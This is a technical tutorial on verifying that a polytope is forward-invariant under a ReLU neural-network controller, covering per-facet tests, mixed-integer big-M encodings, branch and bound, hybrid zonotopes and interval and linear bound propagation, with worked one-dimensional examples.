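# Checking that a set is forward-invariant under a ReLU controller: mixed-integer encodings and linear bound propagation

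## The question: does every successor stay in the set?

A forward-invariant set is a region that a controlled system never leaves once it starts inside. If the set contains no dangerous states, a system that starts there stays safe for as long as the controller runs. For an aircraft, the set might be a region of speeds and angles. Engineers have standard methods for linear systems, but these methods need dynamics that are easy to write down and manipulate, and a system with a neural network in the loop doesn't have them. Song, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Toward AI Trustworthiness*, treat the problem as one of certification, where a vendor delivers a finished controller and an authority has to judge it as it stands.

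Finding a forward-invariant set is hard, but checking a proposed one is easier and only requires showing that every state in the set is still in it after one time step.

### Plant, controller and closed loop

The *plant* is the physical thing under control, a robot for instance. Its *state* x is a list of n numbers, such as positions and velocities, which together with the control input determines what the plant does next. The *controller* is a function π that takes the state and returns an input u = π(x), say a motor torque. Digital controllers work in ticks. Schilling and Zimmermann (2024), in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems*, describe one tick as two moves: the controller computes an input from the current state, and the plant then computes a new state from the old state and the input. Joining the two gives a single map f from states to states, the *closed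 loop*. The state one tick later, f(x), is the *successor* of x. With a linear plant the closed loop has the form

f(x) = Ax + Bπ(x),

where A and B are fixed matrices and all the nonlinearity sits in π.

The map f must be the same at every time step, and x must include everything about the system that affects its future. If the controller has internal memory, x must include the contents of that memory. If a disturbance such as wind gives each state a range of possible successors, any requirement on f(x) must hold for all of them.

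A *ReLU network* is a chain of layers made up of units called neurons. Each neuron adds a constant to a weighted sum of its inputs, with fixed weights, to get its pre-activation z. It then outputs max(0, z), which is called the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. The last layer usually outputs its pre-activations directly.

### Why one step is enough

Let S be the *candidate set*, the set of states proposed as invariant. S is *forward-invariant* when f(x) lies in S for every x in S. In control papers, *positively invariant* is another term for the same property.

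This condition covers only one step, but by induction it guarantees that every trajectory starting in S stays there for all time. If x₀ is in S, then so is its successor x₁ = f(x₀). The condition then applies to x₁, so x₂ is also in S, and so on. Song and colleagues prove this in one line by treating the state after one step as a new starting state. The converse also holds, since a trajectory that never leaves S does not leave it at the first step.

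Safety also requires that S contain no unsafe state and that π(x) respect the actuator limits for every x in S. If π(x) exceeded those limits, the real plant would receive a different input, and f would no longer describe its behaviour. In *Stability and feasibility of neural network-based controllers via output range analysis*, Karg and Lucia (2020) combine one-step containment with the input limits. They conclude that if a set of allowed states passes both checks, every trajectory starting in it satisfies the state and input constraints at every later step. When the limits have the form lower ≤ u ≤ upper, they also show how to avoid the input check by adding two ReLU layers that clip the output to the permitted range. The clipped controller is still a ReLU network, and it agrees with the original wherever the original obeyed the limits.

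The guarantee holds only at the sampling times. For a continuous-time plant, Song and colleagues bound how far the state can move from its last sampled value, enlarge the invariant set by that amount, and check whether the enlarged set still excludes every unsafe state.

Much of the literature on neural controllers instead addresses whether the system stays safe for a limited time. *Closing the Loop* (2026) defines a neural feedback system with a fixed number of steps T and a set of unsafe states for each step up to T. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) likewise addresses safety up to a time τ. Such proofs do not cover later steps. Longer horizons also reduce precision. The usual technique encloses the reachable states in a simple shape, propagates that shape through the next step, and encloses the result again. Drgoňa, Nghiem and colleagues (2025), in *Safe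 Physics-Informed Machine Learning for Dynamics and Control*, describe how the resulting overestimate can grow from step to step, which is known as the wrapping effect. Checking that every successor stays in the set involves only one step, so it avoids this accumulation.

No algorithm can decide in general whether the loop ever reaches an unsafe state, so one cannot always drop the candidate set and check safety directly. Schilling and Zimmermann prove this with a plant that only turns the control input into the next state. They build a ReLU network that executes one instruction of a two-counter machine, a simple computer with two whole-number registers, in each pass through the loop. Three state variables hold the line number and the two registers. The loop reaches an unsafe state exactly when the program halts, and the halting problem for these machines is undecidable. The construction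 uses six hidden layers, whole-number weights and a single starting state. For piecewise affine maps in general, reachability is undecidable from dimension 2 upward, according to *On the Complexity of Bounded Time and Precision Reachability* (2016).

A single pass through the network is much easier to analyze. Schilling and Zimmermann cite a proof by Katz and colleagues that it is NP-complete to decide whether some input in one polyhedron produces an output in another. NP-complete problems can take very long in the worst case, but a computer can always solve them in principle.

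The one-step check is decidable once S is chosen, but a safe loop may have no suitable polytope to choose. Suppose every safe loop had a polytope with rational coefficients that contained the start, missed the target and was forward-invariant. One could then decide safety by listing all polytopes with rational coefficients and testing each for these properties, while simulating the loop alongside. Eventually either a polytope would pass or the simulation would reach the target. Since safety is undecidable, some safe loops must have no such polytope. A failed check therefore shows only that the candidate set is not invariant. The loop may still be safe, because the state may leave S without ever reaching an unsafe state, and a different set may pass.

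The term "control-invariant" has more than one meaning in this field. Karg and Lucia use it for their sets, although their controller is fixed and the property is forward invariance plus the input limits. *Computing the Maximal Controlled Invariant Set for Neural Network Control Systems* (2026) deals with controlled invariance in a weaker sense, where each state in the set needs only some permitted input that keeps the successor inside. A set can have this weaker property even if the given controller applies a different input that drives the state out.

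### Pieces, and neurons that may be on or off

A ReLU neuron passes its pre-activation through when that value is positive (the neuron is on) and outputs zero when it is negative (the neuron is off). If we fix whether each neuron is on or off, the network becomes a composition of affine maps, which is itself affine. Karg and Lucia call such an assignment an activation pattern and show that the states sharing a pattern form a polytope. A ReLU network is therefore *piecewise affine*, meaning that it divides the state space into polytopes and applies one affine formula on each. *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)* (2022) gives an algorithm for writing a network explicitly in this form.

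The number of pieces can be very large, because N neurons allow up to 2^N patterns. Thirty neurons allow more than a billion. Many of these patterns never occur, and over a limited candidate set many neurons do not switch at all. *Pre-activation bounds*, which are lower and upper limits on z over all the states in S, identify neurons that cannot switch. If both bounds are positive, the neuron is on throughout S and acts as an affine function. If both are negative, it is off throughout S and outputs zero. If they have opposite signs, the neuron is *unstable*, meaning it may be on for some states in S and off for others. *Learning Lyapunov Functions for Piecewise Affine Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2020) gives a ReLU with known bounds a binary variable that is 1 when the neuron is on and 0 when it is off. *Control Invariant Sets for Neural Network Dynamical Systems and Recursive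 Feasibility* (2025) also uses binary variables, because an interval of possible inputs does not determine whether a neuron is on or off.

Unstable neurons make the check difficult. If the plant is linear and no neuron is unstable, the closed loop is affine on S, and linear programming can determine whether every successor stays in S. Each unstable neuron can double the number of cases. Loose bounds add to the difficulty because they can straddle zero even for a neuron that never switches.

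Because f is piecewise affine, checking only the corners of S is not enough. It would be enough if f were affine, because an affine function on a polytope takes its largest value at a corner. For example, consider the plant with successor x⁺ = u, the controller π(x) = 1.2 − 1.2·max(0, x) − 1.2·max(0, −x) and the candidate set [−1, 1]. Both ends of the interval map to 0, which is inside the set, but the midpoint x = 0 maps to 1.2, which is outside. In discrete time, a state can jump out of the set from deep in its interior, so a check has to cover the interior too.

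### Searching for a violating state

Every state in S has its successor in S exactly when S contains no *violating state*, an x in S with f(x) outside S. Checking invariance therefore means either finding a violating state or proving that none exists. *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2024) uses the same reformulation for ReLU networks in general, replacing a claim about all inputs with a search for one input in the input set whose output falls outside the output set. Any solution is a counterexample that an engineer can simulate.

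Finding a counterexample can take much less work than proving invariance, because a search can stop at the first counterexample, while a proof has to rule out every case. *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks* (2020) tests whether polytopes are invariant for randomly generated linear plants with ReLU-type controllers. None of the polytopes was invariant, as one would expect of random systems, and the tool almost always found a counterexample early, so the running times are weak evidence of how long a proof of invariance would take.

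A check is *sound* if every set it certifies is forward-invariant, and *complete* if it certifies every forward-invariant set. An unsound check can give a *false pass*, which is a certificate for a set that the state can leave. An incomplete check can give a *false failure*, in which it doesn't certify a set that is forward-invariant. A false pass is worse for safety, whereas a false failure wastes time and may lead designers to reject a good controller.

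Practical tools often return one of three answers. Song and colleagues treat the whole closed loop as one network and check it with α,β-CROWN, a program that tries to prove bounds on network outputs. It returns "true" for a proof, "false" when a violating state exists, and "unknown" when it can establish neither within the time limit. If the set is invariant, "unknown" is a false failure, and the result doesn't show whether more time would have helped.

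If simulations from a million starting states never leave the set, that is evidence that the set is invariant, but a simulation from an unsampled state could still leave it. Drgoňa and colleagues write that sampling methods scale well but often sacrifice completeness, by which they seem to mean coverage of every case. Under the definitions above, this is a loss of soundness.

### One test per facet

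Now suppose S is a polytope, a bounded region with flat sides. Then S is the set of states x that satisfy Hx ≤ h for some matrix H and vector h, meaning H_i x ≤ h_i for every row i. Each row defines a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary, and S is where all the half-spaces overlap. Each full flat side of S is called a facet and lies on the boundary of one of these half-spaces.

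A successor f(x) lies outside S when it breaks at least one row. This splits the search for a violating state into separate searches, one per row, each of which asks how large H_i f(x) can get. The *facet test* for row i computes

max H_i f(x) over all x in S

and compares the result with h_i. The set S is forward-invariant if and only if every row passes, meaning that each maximum is at most h_i.

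By definition, S is forward-invariant when f(x) lies in S for every x in S, which means that H_i f(x) ≤ h_i for every x in S and every row i. Because S is closed and bounded and f is continuous, H_i f(x) has a maximum over S. The inequality for row i therefore holds at every x in S exactly when that maximum is at most h_i. Redundant rows in H add tests but do not change the answer. Teichrib and Schulze Darup (2025), in *A mixed-integer framework for analyzing neural network-based controllers for piecewise affine systems*, state the same equivalence for loops with disturbances, so a set with l hyperplanes takes l maximisations there too.

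One might suspect that something gets lost on the way. The facet tests measure the image f(S), the set of all successors, in a handful of directions only, and this image can have an awkward shape. Schilling and Zimmermann note that a ReLU network turns a polyhedron into a finite union of polyhedra, and *Automated Reachability Analysis of Neural Network-Controlled Systems via Adaptive Polytopes* (2022) points out that the reachable sets of such loops are not convex. (A set is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points.)

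Let S be the square with both coordinates between −1 and 1, and let f send (x₁, x₂) to (0.5x₁, 0.5|x₁|), which a ReLU network can compute because |x₁| = max(0, x₁) + max(0, −x₁). The image of S is a V with its tips at (−0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5). It is not convex, because it does not contain the point halfway between the tips, (0, 0.5). The four facet tests return 0.5 to the right, 0.5 to the left, 0.5 upwards and 0 downwards. These values give a rectangle around the V, most of which is empty. The tests still decide containment correctly because S is convex. It is the intersection of four half-spaces, one for each facet, and a set of any shape lies in a half-space exactly when its farthest point in the direction of that facet does.

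Karg and Lucia note that the maximum is exact for each hyperplane, but the polytope formed by all the maxima generally over-approximates the true image. This would matter if we used this polytope as the starting set for a second step, but the invariance check involves only one step.

The *margin* of facet i is its limit minus the maximum, h_i − max H_i f(x). A positive margin means that no successor reaches the facet, and a negative one means that some state in the set has a successor beyond it. The margin scales with row i and h_i, so margins are comparable only between rows of equal norm. Mixed-integer programming can compute the maximum exactly, but the check doesn't require the exact value. Linear bounds can give an upper bound with less computation, and that bound is sufficient if it exceeds the maximum by no more than the margin.

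A box in n dimensions has a lower and an upper limit on each coordinate, so it has 2n facets and needs one test for each. A plant with twelve state variables needs 24 tests, although the box has 4,096 corners. Any other polytope needs one test for each inequality that defines it. Karg and Lucia work through a plant with two state variables, each between −5 and 5, and inputs between −1 and 1. (They call the plant a double integrator, although the matrix they print is a rotation by one radian.) Their controller has a single hidden layer of ten neurons, and its output is clipped. Their candidate set has ten facets, so the check takes ten maximisations. The resulting polytope lies inside the candidate set. Together with the clipping, this proves that the state and input constraints hold for all time. A candidate set with a curved boundary cannot be described by a finite list of linear inequalities,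 so it needs a different test.

### A loop that one can solve by hand

The smallest useful example has one state variable. The plant doubles the state at every step and adds the control input, and the controller is a ReLU network with two hidden neurons:

x⁺ = 2x + π(x), π(x) = −2.2·max(0, x) + 2.2·max(0, −x).

The candidate set is the interval [−1, 1], defined by the inequalities x ≤ 1 and −x ≤ 1. Without control, the plant would leave this interval in one step from any state farther than 0.5 from zero, so invariance depends on the controller.

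The two neurons have pre-activations x and −x. Over the candidate set both range from −1 to 1, so both neurons are unstable. For positive x the left neuron is on and the right one off, which gives π(x) = −2.2x. For negative x the modes swap, and π(x) = 2.2·(−x), which is again −2.2x. The two pieces carry the same formula, and the closed loop is

x⁺ = 2x − 2.2x = −0.2x

everywhere. The largest successor is 0.2, at x = −1, and the smallest is −0.2, at x = 1. Both facet tests return 0.2 against a limit of 1, so the margin is 0.8 on each side. The interval is forward-invariant with plenty of room: a state that starts at 1 moves to −0.2, then to 0.04, and dies away.

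The input limits need to be checked separately. The controller produces inputs of magnitude up to 2.2. If the actuator were limited to 0.9, the state 1 would move to 2 − 0.9 = 1.1, and the interval would no longer be invariant.

The answer took two lines of algebra here because, with only two neurons, it is easy to see that the network computes the linear function −2.2x. No such simplification is visible in a real network, which has hundreds of weights across several layers and slopes that differ from piece to piece. Where the controller cancels most of the plant's motion, as it does here, a calculation reveals the cancellation only if it tracks how both depend on the same x.

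## The exact check: the controller as mixed-integer constraints

If the closed loop were affine, each facet test would be a *linear program*, which maximises a linear function subject to linear equations and inequalities. Solvers handle these quickly, even with thousands of variables. A ReLU network is not affine, but each of its neurons has only two modes. A *mixed-integer linear program* can express the choice between them because it restricts some variables to whole numbers. An *exact encoding* is a set of mixed-integer linear constraints whose solutions are precisely the network's input-output pairs. It turns the facet test into a standard optimisation problem without approximating the controller.

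### One neuron, one binary variable

Take a neuron with pre-activation z and output y = max(0, z). Suppose that l ≤ z ≤ u for every state in the candidate set, with l negative and u positive, so the neuron is unstable. Let t be a *binary variable*, which is either 0 or 1. The encoding consists of four inequalities:

- y ≥ 0
- y ≥ z
- y ≤ z − l(1 − t)
- y ≤ ut

If t = 1, the neuron is on. The third inequality becomes y ≤ z, which together with y ≥ z gives y = z, and y ≥ 0 then rules out negative values of z. The fourth inequality becomes y ≤ u, which holds anyway.

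If t = 0, the neuron is off. The fourth inequality becomes y ≤ 0, so y = 0, and y ≥ z then rules out positive z. The third inequality becomes y ≤ z − l, which already holds because z is at least l. At z = 0, both values of t are possible and both give y = 0. For every z between l and u, the constraints therefore allow exactly one value of y, max(0, z).

The numbers −l and u are *big-M constants*, named after the letter traditionally used for a number large enough to make an inequality have no effect. Each does this for one value of t. Any valid bounds work, but a constant that is too small removes real states from the search and can cause a false pass. *Stability Verification of Neural Network Controllers using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Schwan, Jones and Kuhn, 2022) gives the same four inequalities for one neuron. That version is a better starting point for copying the encoding than the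 paper's formula for a whole network, which swaps the lower and upper bounds.

### The program for one facet

A full network needs one copy of these inequalities per neuron, plus equations that connect the layers. Let Wᵏ and bᵏ be the weights and constants of layer k, and let K be the number of hidden layers. Since u now stands for an upper bound, write v for the control input. With a linear plant, the program for row i of H is to maximise H_i x⁺ subject to:

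- Hx ≤ h, which places the state in the candidate set
- y⁰ = x, and zᵏ = Wᵏyᵏ⁻¹ + bᵏ for each hidden layer k from 1 to K
- the four inequalities above for each hidden neuron, with its own l, u and t
- v = Wᴷ⁺¹yᴷ + bᴷ⁺¹
- x⁺ = Ax + Bv

The same variable x appears in the network's first layer and in the plant equation, so the encoding preserves any cancellation between the controller and the plant.

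Schwan and colleagues prove that exact encodings can always be chained this way. If two functions each have an exact encoding, so does their composition, because one can set the first function's output variables equal to the second's input variables. They also give encodings for piecewise affine functions, so a piecewise affine plant fits into the same program.

Stable neurons need no binary variable. The four inequalities can be replaced by y = z if l ≥ 0, and by y = 0 if u ≤ 0. The encoding therefore has one binary variable per unstable neuron, and there are usually fewer unstable neurons when the candidate set is smaller. The programs for different facets differ only in their objective, so they can all use the same pre-activation bounds.

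### How a solver finds the maximum

Solvers for mixed-integer programs use *branch and bound*. The solver first lets every t take any value between 0 and 1, which gives a linear program called the *root relaxation*. Its maximum is at least as large as the true one, since every solution of the original program is still allowed. If every t in the relaxation's solution is 0 or 1, the solver has found the true maximum. Otherwise it picks a t with a fractional value and *branches*, creating one subproblem with t = 0 and another with t = 1. It then relaxes and solves each subproblem, branching again where necessary.

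The solver keeps an *incumbent*, the best value of any genuine solution found so far. Incumbents are easy to get here, because running the state x from any relaxed solution through the real network and plant gives a real successor. The largest relaxation value among the unsettled subproblems gives an upper *bound* on what is still possible. The solver discards a subproblem when its relaxation value is no larger than the incumbent, and it has the exact maximum when the incumbent and the bound meet.

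An invariance check can stop before the solver finds the exact maximum. Row i passes once the upper bound is at or below h_i. If the incumbent exceeds h_i, its x is a violating state and the candidate set fails. A large margin therefore saves work, because the bound doesn't have to fall as far. The bound also remains valid if the solver runs out of time. Schwan and colleagues rely on this to compute certain big-M constants, stopping the solver after a fixed time and taking the best bound it has reached.

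In the example loop, the program for the right-hand facet maximises

2x − 2.2y₁ + 2.2y₂,

where y₁ = max(0, x) and y₂ = max(0, −x). Both pre-activations lie between −1 and 1. When t may be fractional, the third and fourth inequalities together allow y to be as large as u(z − l)/(u − l). The pair (z, y) can then lie anywhere in the triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u), whereas the true graph of the ReLU consists of only two of its sides. The root relaxation reaches its maximum at x = 0 with y₁ = 0, y₂ = 0.5 and t₂ = 0.5. The value is 2.2 × 0.5 = 1.1, which is above the limit of 1 and so doesn't settle the test. The real successor of x = 0 is 0, so the incumbent is 0.

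The solver now branches on t₂:

- With t₂ = 1 the second neuron is on, so y₂ = −x and x ≤ 0. The objective becomes −0.2x − 2.2y₁, which is at most 0.2, at x = −1.
- With t₂ = 0 the second neuron is off, so y₂ = 0 and x ≥ 0. Since y₁ ≥ x, the objective is at most −0.2x, which is at most 0.

The bound is now 0.2. The state x = −1 has the successor 0.2, so this bound is the exact maximum. The solver found it by solving three linear programs, without having to branch on the first neuron. The left-hand facet works the same way with the roles of the neurons swapped.

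In the worst case the solver has to branch on every unstable neuron and solve a linear program for each on-off pattern. With 50 unstable neurons, this would take about 36 years at a million linear programs per second. No known algorithm avoids exponential growth in general. A plant with A = 0 and B equal to the identity matrix takes the network's output as its next state, so the facet test is at least as hard as analysing a single pass through the network, which is NP-hard. In practice the solver discards most of the search tree early, and how early depends largely on the bounds l and u.

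### Why tight bounds matter

Suppose an engineer sets l = −10 and u = 10 for both neurons in the example loop, to be safe, without computing any bounds. The encoding is still exact, because −10 and 10 are valid limits. But the triangle is much larger, and at x = 0 it allows y₂ to reach 5 instead of 0.5. The root relaxation therefore gives 2.2 × 5 = 11 instead of 1.1. Branching on t₂ still brings the value down to 0.2, because l and u don't affect the solution once t₂ is 0 or 1.

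With two neurons, the looser constants add no branching, since the solver must branch once either way. But if the gain were 1.9 instead of 2.2, the root relaxation with tight bounds would give 0.95, and the facet would pass without any branching. With bounds of −10 and 10, it would give 9.5, and the solver would still have to branch. In a network with many neurons, such excesses add up, and the solver may have to fix many more neurons before the bound falls below the limit. Schwan and colleagues also warn that a constant that is much too large can make the calculation numerically unstable.

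The fastest way to compute bounds is *interval arithmetic*. The bounds on the first layer come directly from the candidate set. For each later neuron, one multiplies the bounds on its inputs by the weights, swapping lower and upper where a weight is negative, and adds everything up. This takes about as much computation as running the network twice, but it treats a neuron's inputs as if they could vary independently.

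A second method maximises and minimises each pre-activation by linear programming, subject to the relaxed constraints of all earlier layers. This takes two linear programs per neuron, but it keeps some of the relationships between neurons that intervals lose. Suppose the controller in the example had a second-layer neuron with pre-activation y₁ + y₂ − 1.5. Since y₁ + y₂ = |x|, the true range is −1.5 to −0.5 and the neuron is always off. Intervals allow y₁ and y₂ to both equal 1, which gives a range of −1.5 to 0.5, so the neuron appears unstable and receives a binary variable. The linear program contains the inequalities y₁ ≤ (1 + x)/2 and y₂ ≤ (1 − x)/2, which sum to y₁ + y₂ ≤ 1, so it finds the true range and the neuron needs no binary variable.

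Mixed-integer programs can also compute the exact range of every neuron. Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks*, note that this takes two programs per neuron and soon becomes intractable as layers widen. They instead use CROWN, which propagates linear bounds through the network and runs on a graphics processor. Their final sets are still exact because the encoding is exact for any valid bounds, however loose. Linear bound propagation can therefore speed up the exact check, as well as serve as a check on its own.

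### Stronger inequalities

The relaxation can be loose even with perfect bounds. The triangle depends on a neuron's inputs only through their weighted sum z, so it ignores the limits on each input. Take y = max(0, x₁ + x₂) with both inputs between −1 and 1. The pre-activation ranges from −2 to 2, and the triangle gives y ≤ 1 + (x₁ + x₂)/2. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1 the true output is 0, but this inequality allows 1. The inequality y ≤ 1 + x₂ also holds on the whole square, because neither 0 nor x₁ + x₂ can exceed 1 + x₂. Adding it to the program forces y = 0 at that point.

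Schwan and colleagues refer to Anderson and colleagues' *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks* (2020) for such extra inequalities, or *cuts*. One neuron can have a cut for every subset of its inputs, so a solver adds only those that the current relaxed solution violates. As a compromise, Tsay and colleagues' *Partition-Based Formulations for Mixed-Integer Optimization of Trained ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) divides a neuron's inputs into a few groups and uses limits on the sum of each group. More groups give a tighter relaxation but a larger program.

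Neither method would improve the example loop. Each neuron has a single input, so the triangle is already the smallest convex set that contains its graph. The relaxation is loose because it treats the two neurons separately. At x = 0 it allows y₁ = 0 and y₂ = 0.5, although the true outputs always satisfy y₁ − y₂ = x. Adding this equation to the program reduces the objective to −0.2x, and the root relaxation then gives the exact answer, 0.2, without branching. Finding such relations by eye is impractical in a network with hundreds of neurons.

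### From image classifiers to invariant sets

Much of this technique comes from work on neural networks outside control. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake used mixed-integer programs to determine whether small changes to an image could change a classifier's answer, in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, which first appeared in 2017. Schwan and colleagues cite this paper for both the ReLU encoding and the use of linear programs to tighten its bounds. Karg and Lucia took their encoding from a 2018 paper by Dutta and colleagues on the output ranges of neural networks.

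Karg and Lucia were early to apply the encoding to invariance. In their ten-facet case study, clipping the output adds two neurons to the ten hidden ones, so each facet program has at most twelve binary variables. They report no solve times, but twelve binary variables allow only 4,096 combinations, which a modern solver could enumerate. The plant is also mild, because its matrix is a rotation and the state would circle indefinitely without control, whereas the state of a true double integrator would drift away. The case study therefore confirms that the method works but gives little idea of how far it scales.

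They use one constant M for all neurons and require it to exceed the largest output of any neuron. This requirement covers only positive pre-activations. Because M replaces both −l and u, it must also be at least as large as the magnitude of the most negative pre-activation.

The same encoding can be used to check several steps. Karg and Lucia chain k copies of the closed loop, each with its own binary variables, and maximise over the state after k steps. They first adjust the network's last layer so that it exactly matches a standard linear controller near the equilibrium. Using six copies, with up to 72 binary variables in total, they show that every trajectory from the candidate set enters, within six steps, a small region where this linear feedback brings it to the equilibrium. Invariance alone would not prove convergence, since a state can stay in a set forever without approaching the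 equilibrium.

### Hybrid zonotopes

Another exact representation describes the set of successors itself. A *zonotope* is a set of the form c + Gξ, where c is a fixed centre, G is a matrix and every entry of ξ ranges over [−1, 1]. Each column of G, or *generator*, stretches the set in one direction. A *hybrid zonotope* also has binary generators, whose coefficients can only be −1 or 1, and it may have linear equations that link the coefficients. Zhang and Xu write it as

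{ Gᶜξᶜ + Gᵇξᵇ + c : Aᶜξᶜ + Aᵇξᵇ = b },

with the entries of ξᶜ in [−1, 1] and those of ξᵇ equal to −1 or 1. In one dimension, for example, the set of all ξᶜ + 2ξᵇ consists of the two intervals [−3, −1] and [1, 3]. Each choice of the binary coefficients gives one convex piece, so a short description can stand for a very large number of pieces.

The graph of an unstable ReLU consists of two line segments, which a hybrid zonotope can represent exactly. To propagate a set through a network, one applies each layer's weights as a linear map and intersects the result with the ReLU graphs. Both operations only rearrange and enlarge matrices, without a solver. In Zhang and Xu's construction, each unstable neuron adds four continuous generators, one binary generator and three equations.

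Once the hybrid zonotope is built, finding its farthest point in the direction of a facet is still a mixed-integer program with one binary variable per unstable neuron, so a single facet test still takes exponential time in the worst case. But one can reuse the set and also run the construction backwards. Zhang and Xu compute the set of all states from which the loop reaches a given target. If the target were the region just beyond a facet, the result would include every state in the candidate set that lands there, whereas a facet test finds only one.

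Their paper computes reachable sets over a fixed number of steps for *recurrent* networks, which carry an internal memory from one time step to the next. An invariance check for such a loop would have to include the memory in the state. Their limit on the number of binary variables carries over most directly. They give each unstable neuron with bounds α and β a score of −αβ/2, the area of its triangle. The highest-scoring neurons, up to the chosen limit, keep their exact graphs, and triangles replace the rest. The resulting set always contains the true one, never grows as the limit rises, and is exact once the limit covers all unstable neurons. They illustrate this with five different limits on a recurrent network of ten hidden neurons that imitates a controlled double integrator.

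A neuron's score is the same whichever facet is being tested, which can matter for invariance. In the example loop, both neurons score 0.5. If only one may keep its exact graph, choosing the second brings the right-hand facet down to 0.2, while choosing the first leaves it at 1.1. The reverse is true for the left-hand facet.

### Comparing the network with a stable baseline

Many neural controllers imitate an existing controller that is too slow to run on the device. Often this is *model predictive control* (MPC), which solves an optimisation problem at every tick to plan the next few inputs, then applies the first. If the MPC controller is known to keep the state inside a set even when its inputs are off by some amount, we can prove that the network also keeps the state inside that set by showing that its outputs never differ from the MPC inputs by more than that amount.

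For a linear plant with linear constraints and a quadratic cost, MPC also has an exact encoding, so the largest difference between the two controllers is again the maximum of a mixed-integer program. At the optimum, each inequality in the MPC problem either holds with equality or has a multiplier of zero and doesn't influence the solution. Schwan and colleagues use one binary variable per inequality to choose between these cases. The program therefore has binary variables for both the unstable neurons and the MPC inequalities, but it doesn't need a list of the invariant set's facets, which may be very numerous, because the MPC constraints already define the set.

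Schwan and colleagues apply this to a DC-DC power converter, which has two states, a current and a voltage, and one input. They design an MPC controller that tolerates input errors of up to 0.1 and train a network with two hidden layers of 50 neurons on 5,000 samples of the controller's output. The worst-case difference between the network and the controller is 0.073, which is within this tolerance, so the network satisfies the constraints wherever the MPC problem has a solution. For a related series of networks, they find that solve times grow exponentially with the number of layers and of neurons per layer, and also increase with the MPC planning horizon. They still consider the times manageable, noting that a statistical method took roughly 500 hours to reach 99% confidence on a problem of similar size.

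Fabiani and Goulart (2021), in *Reliably-stabilizing piecewise-affine neural network controllers*, use the optimal cost V(x) of the MPC problem to define the set. Under the MPC controller, V falls at every step to at most γV(x), for some γ below 1. The network's error moves the successor by at most w, which can raise V by at most Lw, where L limits how steeply V can rise. If V(x) ≤ b, the value at the next step is therefore at most γb + Lw. This is below b when w is less than (1 − γ)b/L, so the set of states with V(x) ≤ b is then forward-invariant. The boundary of such a set is generally curved, so the facet test would not apply.

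They test the method on systems of two to four masses connected by springs and dampers, with four to eight state variables and up to three inputs. The table lists their six cases, and the neuron counts include the output units. The times are for computing the worst-case error on a four-core laptop.

| Neurons | Hidden layers | Worst-case error | Tolerated error | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
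| 41 | 2 | 0.002 | 1.52 | 13 |
| 42 | 2 | 0.007 | 1.78 | 225 |
| 73 | 2 | 0.283 | 1 | 1,179 |
| 62 | 2 | 0.009 | 0.72 | 825 |
| 62 | 2 | 0.007 | 0.71 | 1,083 |
| 63 | 3 | 0.031 | 0.47 | 2,126 |

The error is below the tolerated value in every case, usually by a wide margin. Fabiani and Goulart conclude that the time depends only weakly on the number of state variables and strongly on the number of inputs. The first two rows support the conclusion about inputs, since one more input raises the time from 13 to 225 seconds with almost the same number of neurons. Their other comparison, between the last two rows, is less clear because the network also gains a third hidden layer. The tolerated errors are a weakness if the table is used as a proof of invariance. The worst-case errors come from an exact method, but the tolerated errors depend on L and the size of the set, which Fabiani and Goulart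 estimated numerically. If the true L is larger than the estimate, the true tolerance is smaller.

A comparison with a baseline can also reject an invariant set. In the example loop, the baseline controller −2x brings every state to 0 in one step. The interval [−1, 1] then tolerates input errors of up to 1, and the network differs from the baseline by at most 0.2, so the comparison succeeds. The baseline −1.5x gives x⁺ = 0.5x and tolerates errors of up to 0.5, but the network differs from it by as much as 0.7, so the comparison fails even though the set is still invariant under the network. It fails because it uses only the size of the difference, −0.7x, and ignores that this difference always pushes the state back towards zero. The facet test works on the network's own loop, so it returns 0.2 with or without a baseline.

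## The relaxed check: linear bounds through the controller

*Bound propagation* computes an upper bound on H_i f(x) by carrying simple limits through the layers of the network, without a solver or binary variables. The limits always contain the true values, so the check is sound. It isn't complete, and it rejects the example loop's candidate set despite a margin of 0.8 on each side.

### Interval propagation

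The simplest bounds are intervals, which can also supply the pre-activation bounds for the exact check. *A Toolbox for Fast Interval Arithmetic in numpy* (Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan, 2023) extends interval bounds from networks to general formulas by giving each elementary operation its own interval rule.

In the example loop, x lies in [−1, 1], so both neurons have outputs in [0, 1] and the control −2.2y₁ + 2.2y₂ lies in [−2.2, 2.2]. The term 2x lies in [−2, 2]. Adding the two intervals gives an upper bound of 4.2 on the successor, which exceeds the limit of 1 even though the true maximum is 0.2.

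All of this error comes from the final addition. The interval for the control is exact, since the controller does produce both 2.2 and −2.2. But the control equals 2.2 only at x = −1, where 2x = −2, and the interval sum combines it with 2x = 2, which occurs at x = 1. Two separate intervals don't capture the fact that the control always opposes the state.

The same loss occurs in formulas without a network. Harapanahalli and colleagues compare (x + 1)² with x² + 2x + 1 on [−1, 1]. Interval arithmetic gives the exact range, [0, 4], for the first form but [−1, 4] for the second, because it bounds x² and 2x independently.

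Suppose the plant has one state variable and follows x⁺ = ax + v, where v is the control, and the candidate set is an interval of width w. Interval propagation gives a successor range of width |a|w plus the width of the control range. If |a| is greater than 1, this range is wider than the candidate set whatever the controller, so the check always fails. It therefore can't certify a controller that keeps an expanding plant inside the set, which is often the reason for having a controller. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (Everett, Habibi and colleagues, 2021) likewise calls it excessively conservative to apply both extremes of the control at every state.

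### Two lines per neuron

To preserve the connection with x, one can bound each quantity by linear functions of x instead of by numbers. Affine layers and stable neurons need no approximation. For an unstable neuron with pre-activation bounds l < 0 < u, the *linear relaxation* is

αz ≤ max(0, z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l),

where α is any number between 0 and 1. The upper line joins the points (l, 0) and (u, u) on the graph of the ReLU, and it lies above the graph because the ReLU is convex. The lower line passes through the origin. For positive z it is at most z, and for negative z it is at most 0.

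The upper line is one side of the triangle from the exact check. The other two sides are y ≥ 0 and y ≥ z, which correspond to α = 0 and α = 1. Values of α in between give lower lines between these two. Bound propagation uses only one lower line per neuron at a time, so the choice of α affects the resulting bounds.

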